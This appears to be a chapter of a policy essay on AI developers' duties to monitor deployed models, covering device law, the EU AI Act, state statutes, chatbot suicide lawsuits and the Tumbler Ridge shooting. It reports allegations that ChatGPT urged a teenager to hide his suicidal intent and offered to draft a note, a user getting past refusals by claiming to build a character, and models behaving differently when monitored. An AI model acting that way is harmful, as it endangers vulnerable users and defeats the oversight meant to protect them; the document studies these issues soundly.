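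A developer whose chatbot falls outside these rules loses a defence, but somebody must still show that the developer has a duty to monitor. The reasons behind the rules are therefore a better guide to whether such a duty should exist than the rules' definitions are. People confide in chatbots at least as freely as in friends, so the privacy objection to searching their messages for signs of crime is as strong as it is for email. A classifier that guesses at users' intentions also has the same problem with false alarms as one that searches for grooming.

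Those reasons give a developer much less protection for its model's replies. A company that checks its own product for dangerous instructions is not policing other people's speech, and it can correct a fault without identifying anyone. It built the model, so premise 1 is easier to defend than it was for Twitter. In practice, though, checking replies is hard to separate from reading users' messages. "Yes, that should be enough" is harmless if the user asked about paint but dangerous if they asked about sleeping pills, and no classifier can tell which without reading the question. A duty to check replies therefore requires some automatic reading of users' messages, but it does not require the developer to keep a file on the user or call the police.

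## Medical devices and AI statutes: monitoring required after sale

Legislators who refuse to make platforms search their users' posts have long required manufacturers to look for faults in their own products. Premise 1 of the repaired argument is easy to accept here, because a company that sells heart valves creates the risk that one will be faulty. Lawyers call this duty post-market monitoring, or post-market surveillance, and the first AI statutes borrow heavily from it.

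### How device makers watch what they have sold

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Its original text requires every manufacturer to run a surveillance system that gathers data "actively and systematically" throughout a device's lifetime. Fimea's *System and plan*, a guide from the Finnish medicines agency, explains that manufacturers cannot rely on complaints and incident reports alone and must also seek out information about their own devices and similar ones.

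Surveillance starts with a written plan. Among other things, the manufacturer must state in advance how it will decide whether minor incidents have become significantly more common, and over what period it will count them. Otherwise it could wait for the results and choose the period that looked best. Suppose a company expects 20 false readings a month from the glucose meters it has sold, and it receives reports of 34. If the errors are independent, the monthly count typically varies by about the square root of 20, or 4.5, so 34 is about three times the usual variation above the forecast:

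(34 − 20) / √20 ≈ 3.1

If a company forecasts 20 errors from a device and then counts 34, the difference is unlikely to be chance. If such errors could put patients at unacceptable risk, the company must report the trend even if no patient has been seriously harmed. But if sales have doubled since the forecast, the company should expect 40 errors, and 34 is fewer than expected. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must therefore include sales figures in regular safety reports and, where practicable, how often people use the device. They must update these reports at least once a year for the two highest risk classes and every two years for the class below. An outside body reviews the reports for implants and the highest-risk devices.

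The manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody has died or unexpectedly become seriously ill, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident counts must report it anyway. The manufacturer must then investigate, correct the fault where necessary, and tell users about the correction in a notice that does not understate the danger.

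The amount of surveillance required depends on the device's risk class and type. The maker of a pacemaker owes more than the maker of a wooden tongue depressor, even if the second company has better statisticians. Like the EU's duties for very large platforms, this rule fits Jonas's argument better than it fits the widening claim. Better instruments still matter a little, since a method that was appropriate ten years ago may not be now.

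### Product duties in American and German courts

American courts generally expect less. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, makes a seller liable for failing to warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. Four conditions must hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.
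- It can identify the people to warn, and can assume they are unaware of the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

According to the institute's commentary, constant monitoring of products in the field is usually too burdensome to require, although the words "should know" could have created a broad duty to look. A seller with good reason to suspect a hidden danger may have to investigate. The main exception is makers of prescription drugs and medical devices, whom courts have traditionally expected to keep testing and monitoring their products after sale.

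Since the general rule depends on the burden of monitoring, it should not apply where monitoring becomes easy enough. A company that sold a lawnmower in 1998 had little idea who owned it five years later or how well it ran. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check each reply as the model produces it, has contact details for most account holders, and can often replace a faulty model overnight instead of warning anybody. In terms of the Hand formula, only the burden of the precaution has changed, so the claim that the duty grows with the ability to monitor is persuasive. However, monitoring a model's replies also affects users' privacy, which the drafters of the general rule did not have to weigh.

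German courts went further, requiring manufacturers to monitor their products without waiting for inexpensive instruments to do it with. Since the early 1980s the Federal Court of Justice has recognised a *Produktbeobachtungspflicht*, a duty to observe one's product, as part of the general duty not to injure others through carelessness. In 1981 it considered claims by apple growers whose fungicide had stopped working because the scab fungus had become resistant. The court held that manufacturers must keep following how their products perform in practice and new research on them. In 1986 it extended the duty to some accessories made by other companies, after a motorcyclist died on a Honda made unstable by a separately sold handlebar fairing.

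AI developers face both problems, since users find new ways around a model's refusals and deployers connect it to other software. Under the German approach, a developer could not excuse itself simply by saying that its model hadn't changed or that someone else had added the dangerous part.

### A sepsis alarm in the pandemic

Medical AI can deteriorate within weeks, whereas fungi take years to become resistant. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) gives the example of programs that warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These programs became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, because hospitals' patients were suddenly very different. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off one of them, made by the health-records company Epic, because of its false alarms. The Food and Drug Administration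 (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had not reviewed Epic's program, so this is an example of deterioration after adoption, not after official approval.

A program can get worse without changing. Suppose 60 out of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The program catches 36 of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 940, producing 94 false alarms, so about 28 per cent of its alarms are correct. Then a new virus brings in many patients with fevers, and the program wrongly flags 25 per cent of those without sepsis. It still catches 36 cases but now produces 235 false alarms, so only 13 per cent of its alarms are correct.

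Nurses would notice the extra alarms first, but a nurse on one ward can't easily tell a bad week from a faulty program. The hospital can find out by comparing alarms with later diagnoses. The manufacturer is best placed to see that the same thing is happening everywhere, if hospitals send it their results. The FDA would probably find out last, because its MAUDE database collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and a program that gradually becomes less useful may never cause anything that people recognise as an incident. Price stresses that MAUDE does not measure how well a device performs overall.

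The reports that do arrive are often poor. Price cites a study by Boris Babic and colleagues of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98 per cent of the reports, and most reports described the error only as a "malfunction". By January 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI devices. It seems likely that few people are checking the ones outside those five, though some may work perfectly. Across devices of all kinds, almost a third of reports arrive late, and most of those are more than six months late.

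Hospitals have little reason to do the monitoring themselves, because insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring. According to Price, poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it, and richer ones may lack the incentive. A manufacturer's duty to monitor is of limited use when the hospital holds the evidence and isn't paid to examine it.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and modelled much of it on product safety law. Article 72 covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or mark exams. It requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires monitoring "proportionate to the nature of the AI technologies and the risks" of the system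 and allows the data to come from deployers or other sources. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents, with deadlines of 15, 10 and two days that closely follow those for medical devices.

The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The dates are less clear for AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates, because Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to these systems since 2 August 2026.

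An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk under the Act, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents aren't necessarily high-risk either. For these systems, the rules about the underlying model matter more. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The developer must test the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art" and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's use. It must also keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Article 55 does not mention post-market monitoring by name, but a developer can hardly keep track of incidents without trying to find them.

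The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, fills in the details. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise "appropriate" monitoring after release to check whether a model's risks are still acceptable. A signatory that builds products on its own model must monitor those too. Suggested methods range from collecting user feedback and watching public forums to privacy-preserving analysis of prompts, outputs, internal activations and chains of thought. A developer could therefore do much of this through aggregate monitoring.

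### State laws on frontier developers

American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models their own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of those internal risks.

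California gives an AI developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the duty begins only at discovery, a company that looks for incidents less will have less to report, as with abuse images on platforms. But a large developer has to publish how it plans to look for incidents, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for not following that plan.

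SB 53 does not cover most of the harm that a chatbot might do to one person. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. (California deals with suicidal users of companion chatbots in a separate law.)

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315. Shorter deadlines alert the authorities sooner but don't help developers detect incidents.

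### Which words make a duty grow

Few of these laws state outright that developers must monitor more as they become able to, but some of their wording has that effect.

| Wording | Where it applies | What happens when methods improve |
|---|---|---|
| "State of the art" | Testing models under Article 55 | The duty grows, because older methods become inadequate |
| "Appropriate" | Monitoring under the Code of Practice | The duty can grow, even beyond the state of the art |
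| "Technically feasible" | Designing risks out of high-risk systems under Article 9 of the AI Act | The duty grows when a new safeguard becomes possible |
| "Proportionate" | Article 72 and medical devices | The duty depends mainly on risk, though a cheaper method may make more monitoring proportionate |
| The company's own framework | California and New York | The duty stays as the company wrote it until the company revises it |
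| A fixed number of days | Incident reports | The duty stays the same |

"Technically feasible" comes closest to the pure widening claim because it sets no limit for cost. The EU seems right to use it in Article 9 for safer design, where users usually lose no privacy, and to use the more cautious "proportionate" for monitoring.

The "state of the art" standard resembles Hand's view of the tugboats, because following industry custom is no defence. But a regulator can apply this standard only if it knows what the best developers do, and their secrecy makes that difficult. A developer that publishes a better method also raises the standard it must meet itself. The state laws create a similar problem, because a company that promises ambitious monitoring can break its promise more easily than one that promises little. Prodigy faced a harsher version of this problem when it was penalised for moderating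 its message boards.

### Whether companies can do what the laws require

Companies may not yet be able to do all this monitoring well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with experts from government, industry and universities. It divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover a system's performance, infrastructure, interactions with people, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. Workshop participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to monitor.

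Even basic performance can be hard to check because the right answer may be unknown. If a hiring program rejects a good applicant, the employer never finds out how well she would have done the job. Without reliable answers for comparison, a provider also struggles to tell whether a program has drifted. Models can respond differently to the same request, so one changed answer is weak evidence of drift. Records may be scattered across several companies' servers, and some models seem to behave differently when they detect monitoring. Rao and colleagues also describe organisations that lack qualified staff or avoid monitoring because of its cost.

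Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, takes the NIST report as evidence of a gap between what the AI Act requires and what companies are technically able to do. Such a gap would not mean that the Act violates "ought implies can", because a provider can always sell the system only for uses where it can check the results. For example, the employer could ask experienced recruiters to assess a random sample of the applicants the program rejected.

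### What recorded incidents reveal

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of monitoring in real failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms, and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026. They excluded scams, deliberate misuse and misinformation, so the study offers little evidence about how well companies watch for criminals. They checked each incident against provisions of the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary NIST framework, using automated analysis based largely on keywords.

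The study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 describes in 77.1 per cent of the 480 incidents. Internal monitoring had detected only 24, or 5 per cent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5 per cent of cases, but usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

Of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5 per cent showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the rest. This is the most striking result but also the weakest, because the analysis used the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of compliance, so incidents that internal monitoring had caught were almost bound to score better. The figures also don't show that companies broke the law, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply to most of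 these incidents and a news report may leave out monitoring that took place.

The database is also likely to miss successful monitoring. If a company catches 99 of every 100 failures before any outsider notices, and publicises none of them, the database will contain only the one it missed, and the company will appear to detect nothing. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their study is better evidence of how little the public can learn about monitoring after a failure than of how much monitoring companies do.

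### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

Responsibility for monitoring is hard to assign when several companies contribute to one system. Suppose a software firm uses a developer's general-purpose model to build a program that ranks job applicants, then sells the program to a supermarket chain. The software firm, as the provider, has the monitoring duty under Article 72. The supermarket chain, as the deployer, must watch how the program works, tell the provider about serious incidents, and keep the records the program generates automatically for at least six months if it controls them. The model's developer has no duty under Article 72 here, though it may have duties under Article 55.

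Now suppose the developer updates its model, and the program starts ranking women lower. The supermarket sees only its own applicants, perhaps too few to notice a pattern. The software firm can compare rankings across all its customers, but it may not know that the model has changed. The developer knows about the update, but not who got the jobs. A rejected applicant may not know that a program ranked her. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, describe the same general problem, that the companies that host models, the companies that build applications and the people who use them hold different information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen these gaps.

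Sharing all activity records would not be a good solution. Rao and colleagues note that the records may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. They list who should monitor as an open question.

A sensible division of monitoring would give each company the checks it can make with the least intrusion, and require it to pass on what the others need. The developer would announce changes to its model, look for faults that affect many customers, and follow public reports about how people combine the model with other software, as German law might expect of a motorcycle maker. The software firm would test rankings for bias after each update. The supermarket would compare the program's rankings with its recruiters' judgements and report the totals. Nobody at the developer would need to read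 a job application. But if the developer knows the other two are not doing their part, it may have to stop supplying the model for hiring.

### Whether paperwork improves detection

All these laws require companies to produce documents, and a company could write excellent ones without detecting any more harm. Inspectors examined the Memphis bridge every year while the crack grew. The FDA's database fills up with reports labeled "malfunction". One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Another complained of waiting months for permission to do field studies, so procedures can delay the work that would reveal a problem.

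The prospect of lawsuits already discourages companies from looking for incidents, and regulators will discourage them further if they treat every incident report as an admission of failure. But if regulators reward companies for filing many reports, they will receive many trivial ones.

Some documents do help with detection, though. A device maker that commits to a threshold in advance can't easily explain away a later rise in errors, and investigators need records to work out what went wrong. The objection is much stronger against documents that only describe a company's procedures than against those that contain results.

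A regulator could therefore ask for results. Suppose an independent tester sends 200 dangerous requests through ordinary accounts, and the developer's monitoring catches 150 of them, or 75 per cent. Chance could easily move that figure by six percentage points in either direction, so a rate of 78 per cent the next year would be little evidence of improvement, but 90 per cent would be a real improvement. The tester could also record how often the developer correctly understood the danger and how quickly it responded. Such a test can't reveal dangers nobody has thought of, but it measures whether monitoring works, and running it doesn't require reading real users' messages.

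## Self-harm in chatbot conversations: is there a duty to find out?

California's SB 53 and similar laws are mainly about disasters, but a chatbot can also harm one person over months of private conversation. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* counts at least 75 American lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots. In some, the family claims that the developer's own software had already detected the danger.

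### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for negligence, selling a defective product, and failing to warn of its dangers. The account below is theirs, and they have not yet had to prove it at trial.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC say that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and picture for the probability that it concerned self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, 181 of them scoring above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user, had recorded that he was 16. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation, and that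 ChatGPT urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

By the lawyers' account, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, so his use grew roughly as fast as the flags did. The share of his messages that raised a flag may hardly have changed. An alarm based on that share could have missed the danger, while one based on the weekly number of flags would probably have caught it.

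Repeated flags are also weaker evidence if they share one innocent explanation. Suppose each of the 23 highest scores had an even chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 23 were wrong would be about one in eight million. But if a user is writing a novel, every score can be wrong for the same reason. Orlins reports in *Objection*, a newsletter by a New York public defender, that OpenAI made a similar point in court, saying that Adam got around its safeguards by claiming to be "building a character". A person or a better program has to read such messages in context. The lawyers say that a picture of his preparations, uploaded shortly before he died, scored 0 per cent for self-harm, although his earlier messages made its meaning clear.

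OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Orlins adds that OpenAI relied on its terms of service, because Adam was under 18 and had no parental consent.

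These arguments address causation better than they address monitoring. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove what effect ChatGPT had, but they also made him more vulnerable, and the 100 referrals suggest that the model often detected the danger. The argument about consent is weak if ChatGPT's memory included his age.

If the family's account is right, the main failure was in intervention, not detection. The Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors, and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The case for refusing to discuss methods is very strong. Ending the conversation is more questionable, because it could leave a desperate person alone. A model can refuse to help with a method and still encourage the user to call someone.

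In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with eleven others against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all twelve until they had a trial judge. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco in October and expect these to be added to the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims that its products were safe.

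### The flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida, killed himself on 2 October 2025 after forming what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. The family sued Google in March 2026. They allege that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it (Lior 2026, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*). Google replied that AI models are not perfect and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline, according to NPR.

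Thirty-eight flags in five weeks is more than one a day, but "sensitive content" can cover many things besides suicide. If nobody at Google read the flagged conversations, the flags were like the genetic result that never reached the doctors treating Christian Millare.

Both families argue mainly that the developer had warning signs and failed to act on them. Lior, a law professor, warns that a legal duty to act on such signs could lead companies to monitor less. Ramakrishnan gives a similar warning about liability. Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that applies only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case. But a company could avoid even that duty by employing no reviewers, just as a platform that never searches for abuse images will rarely have any to report.

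### What aggregate monitoring can show

Some harms are visible only across several conversations. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes one of the October suits. Mathias's parents allege that over three months ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. He died in April 2026. Many of the exchanges in such a sequence might, on their own, look like a reasonable philosophy lesson.

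A developer could have noticed the change in Mathias only by comparing his conversations over several weeks, which would have meant keeping a record of one boy's state of mind. Aggregate monitoring can't detect a change in one person, but it can show whether the model tends to affect many people in the same way.

Suppose that a million teenagers use a chatbot each week, and about 1,000 of them normally show signs of depending on it emotionally. After an update, the number rises to 1,300. By the same calculation as for the glucose meters, and again assuming that the cases are independent, the increase is more than nine times the usual variation:

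(1,300 − 1,000) / √1,000 ≈ 9.5

Most of these teenagers would probably have shown the signs anyway, so no single conversation would reveal that the update was to blame. But the totals are good evidence that something changed, and the developer could withdraw the update without learning anyone's name.

Analysts can also compare short conversations with long ones. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The family's lawyers cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. On requests for self-harm instructions, it scored 100 per cent in single-question tests but 73.5 per cent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The second set may also have contained harder questions. Still, a developer can run long test conversations before release, so it shouldn't have to learn of this kind of weakness from real users.

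In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates from its own monitoring that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI defined the signs it was looking for and measured how often they appeared in real conversations. It warned that the results could change considerably with the method, because such conversations are so rare. An invented example shows why. Suppose that only 0.05 per cent of users really show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. It will report a rate almost three times too high:

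0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1% × 99.95% ≈ 0.145%

Clinicians could correct much of this error by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations, but they also disagree with one another. The experts OpenAI consulted agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were good.

The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy, but that figure is weak evidence of reliable detection because such content is so rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

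The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people think about suicide without using a chatbot, and some users may have felt better after talking to one. To estimate harm, OpenAI would have to compare similar users before and after an update, or follow what happened to users later. But the estimates make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it can't look for this danger, and they suggest that the danger is common enough to justify further investigation.

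### Lange's argument for a duty to know

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe their users this kind of investigation. A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests ahead of their own within a relationship of trust, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. Lange's argument has seven steps:

1. Developers have discretionary control over how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Their choices affect users' mental health, judgement and time.
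2. Users are vulnerable to those choices. They can't inspect the training or the monitoring. They can adjust personalisation settings, choose what to disclose, or leave, but none of this protects them against harm from choices the developer makes for reasons unrelated to their welfare.
3. Over months of use, people come to rely on the developer, as they confide in the assistant and adapt it to themselves.
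4. The developer invited this reliance by designing an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned. It thereby undertook to act in the user's interest, even if its terms of service deny it.
5. That undertaking, together with the user's reasonable reliance on it, makes the relationship fiduciary.
6. A fiduciary has a duty of care, which includes acquiring the knowledge needed to recognise when to act.
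7. Therefore a developer that could detect a gradually accumulating harm, and does not, violates its duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm.

The fourth step is the most important, because control alone does not make someone a fiduciary. Lange points out that employers have discretionary control over matters central to their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. The step is convincing for a companion app that tells a lonely user it will always be there. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, though Lange thinks one qualifies if somebody uses it for months and entrusts it with a lot of personal information. Someone who has used an assistant for six months for help with spreadsheets has hardly been promised emotional care. Lange partly meets this objection by making the duties more demanding where the design invites more reliance.

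A developer can also apply Lange's test by looking at its own design, without reading users' conversations. The test depends on what the assistant is for, how much disclosure it invites and how long people are meant to use it. If the duty depended instead on what each user had confided, OpenAI would have had to read Adam's conversations to find out whether it had a duty to read them.

If Lange is right, he has given a version of premise 1 of the repaired argument that applies specifically to developers. The widening claim then holds within the relationship, because what a developer must know depends on what it could reasonably find out. This also closes the loophole Lior describes, because developers can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

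The seventh step goes too far, however, because it implies a breach even where nobody could have prevented the harm. Doctors have no duty to screen people for a disease that nobody can treat. Lange could reply that developers can't know whether a finding is useful until they have looked, and that they can nearly always change the model or warn users. That is a good reply for unfamiliar harms, but it doesn't justify an intrusive search that the developer already has good reason to think would help nobody.

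Lange limits the duty to a reasonable search. He doesn't trust developers to decide what is reasonable, so he wants outsiders to review any claim that monitoring is infeasible or too expensive. The reviewers should have no commercial ties to the developer. They should see its training data, monitoring systems and cost models, and have the authority to publish what they find. A developer that calls monitoring infeasible but never submits the claim to such a review has not met the standard.

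According to NPR, a Colorado bill requires companies that know a user is a minor to take "technically feasible measures" to stop chatbots from producing sexual content or simulating emotional dependence. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represents families suing AI companies, objects that the companies decide what is feasible. Outside review of those decisions would answer her objection, but legislators would probably have to require it, since few companies would volunteer to show critics their cost models.

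### Objections to information fiduciaries

Lange builds on a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Jack Balkin to treat online companies as "information fiduciaries" for the people whose data they hold. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised that proposal in 2019, arguing that a company that makes money from its users' attention cannot be loyal to both users and shareholders.

A developer that profits from long conversations therefore has a reason not to find out whether they do harm. Lange accepts much of this objection. He says that a developer must eliminate such a conflict or neutralise it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide when the model intervenes, and that it must stop the conflicted activity if it can do neither. He admits that it is hard with current methods to separate engagement from what commercial assistants are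 trained to do. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to let the developer alone judge whether it has fulfilled its duty to know, but it doesn't refute that duty.

It is also unclear who would enforce a duty owed to hundreds of millions of people. Most would never learn that a developer had failed to investigate a harm that affected them, so they could hardly sue. Regulators or auditors would have to do most of the enforcing. Some users would be grateful if the company stepped in during a crisis, but others would feel betrayed. Lange leaves such conflicts between users for later work, but any developer that sets a threshold for intervention has to choose between their preferences now.

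Khan and Pozen also worry that a reassuring label could distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting the business models that cause the conflict. Lange presents his account as an addition to regulation and warns that developers might claim to comply while leaving the conflict in place. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns political tactics and doesn't show that developers have no duty to their users to investigate.

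### Power over users, and the lawsuit over human review

Lange concedes that a duty to know also gives the developer power over its users, because the developer must become able to observe them more closely. Records that show a teenager's decline could also show when a lonely adult is most likely to pay for a subscription. The duty of loyalty forbids using the records that way, but users can't check whether the developer complies. Lange leaves open how to balance the duty of care against privacy and consent, so his argument doesn't establish how closely a developer may watch any one person.

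Some users object to monitoring that already happens. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Some plaintiffs say OpenAI did too little with what it detected, and others say it lets too many people read their conversations. Both could be right, because the Raines want software to end dangerous conversations automatically, without a human reading them, while the privacy suit concerns people reading conversations without permission. A developer could respond to most danger signs automatically, use total counts of them to find faults in the model, and reserve human review for the few cases where a person could do more. It would have to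 tell users clearly about the review, and not in the middle of a long contract.

Having people review every case would be possible but very intrusive. If OpenAI's estimate is right, about 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If each reviewer assessed 100 of them a day, five days a week, the company would need about 2,400 reviewers, which a company of its size could probably afford. But strangers would be reading some of the most painful conversations of more than a million people every week, and many of those people would stop confiding in the chatbot. Some might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, but others might not tell anyone.

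The case for telling somebody is stronger when the user is a child. Mathias Habib's parents say that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities. His mother was asleep in the same house. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress. This respects privacy better than alerts about every user, because both the parent and the teenager know about it, but it doesn't help a child whose parents have never heard of it. An alert can also do harm if the parents are causing the distress, so a developer needs to be able to contact another trusted adult or a crisis service instead.

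### What California requires of companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, creates a limited duty to look for self-harm in chatbot conversations. It covers companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs through a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Companion apps clearly qualify, but developers of general-purpose assistants have more room to argue that their products do not.

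A company that offers a companion chatbot must have a procedure for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If users might think they are talking to a person, the company must tell them that they are not. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from showing these users sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

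A company can't refer users in danger to a crisis service unless its software checks their messages for signs of danger. SB 243 therefore requires a form of monitoring, but the software can do it within the conversation, without a person reading the messages or a permanent record of the user's mental health. The law doesn't expressly require the company to look for harm that develops over weeks, which Lange would require.

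It also relies heavily on referrals, whose value is uncertain. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. From July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, along with their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will show how often the software detected possible risk, but not whether anyone called the crisis service or was safer afterwards. A company could find out more without reading any conversations by randomly assigning users to different forms of referral and counting how many in each group opened the link to the service.

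## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: what a developer owes once it has seen a threat

The lawsuits over self-harm concerned danger to the user, but the Tumbler Ridge case concerns violence against others. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old ChatGPT user, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI's staff had reviewed her account eight months earlier and closed it, but had not told the police. The victims' case is mainly about whether OpenAI had a duty to act on a danger it had already seen, though that duty is hard to separate from a duty to monitor users in the first place.

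### What OpenAI admits

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence on 26 February. In June 2025 an automatic system detected the user's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because, O'Leary wrote, it had found no "credible and imminent planning".

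Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her, and the company discovered the second account only after her name became public. On the day of the attack, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Global News reports that 27 people were injured.

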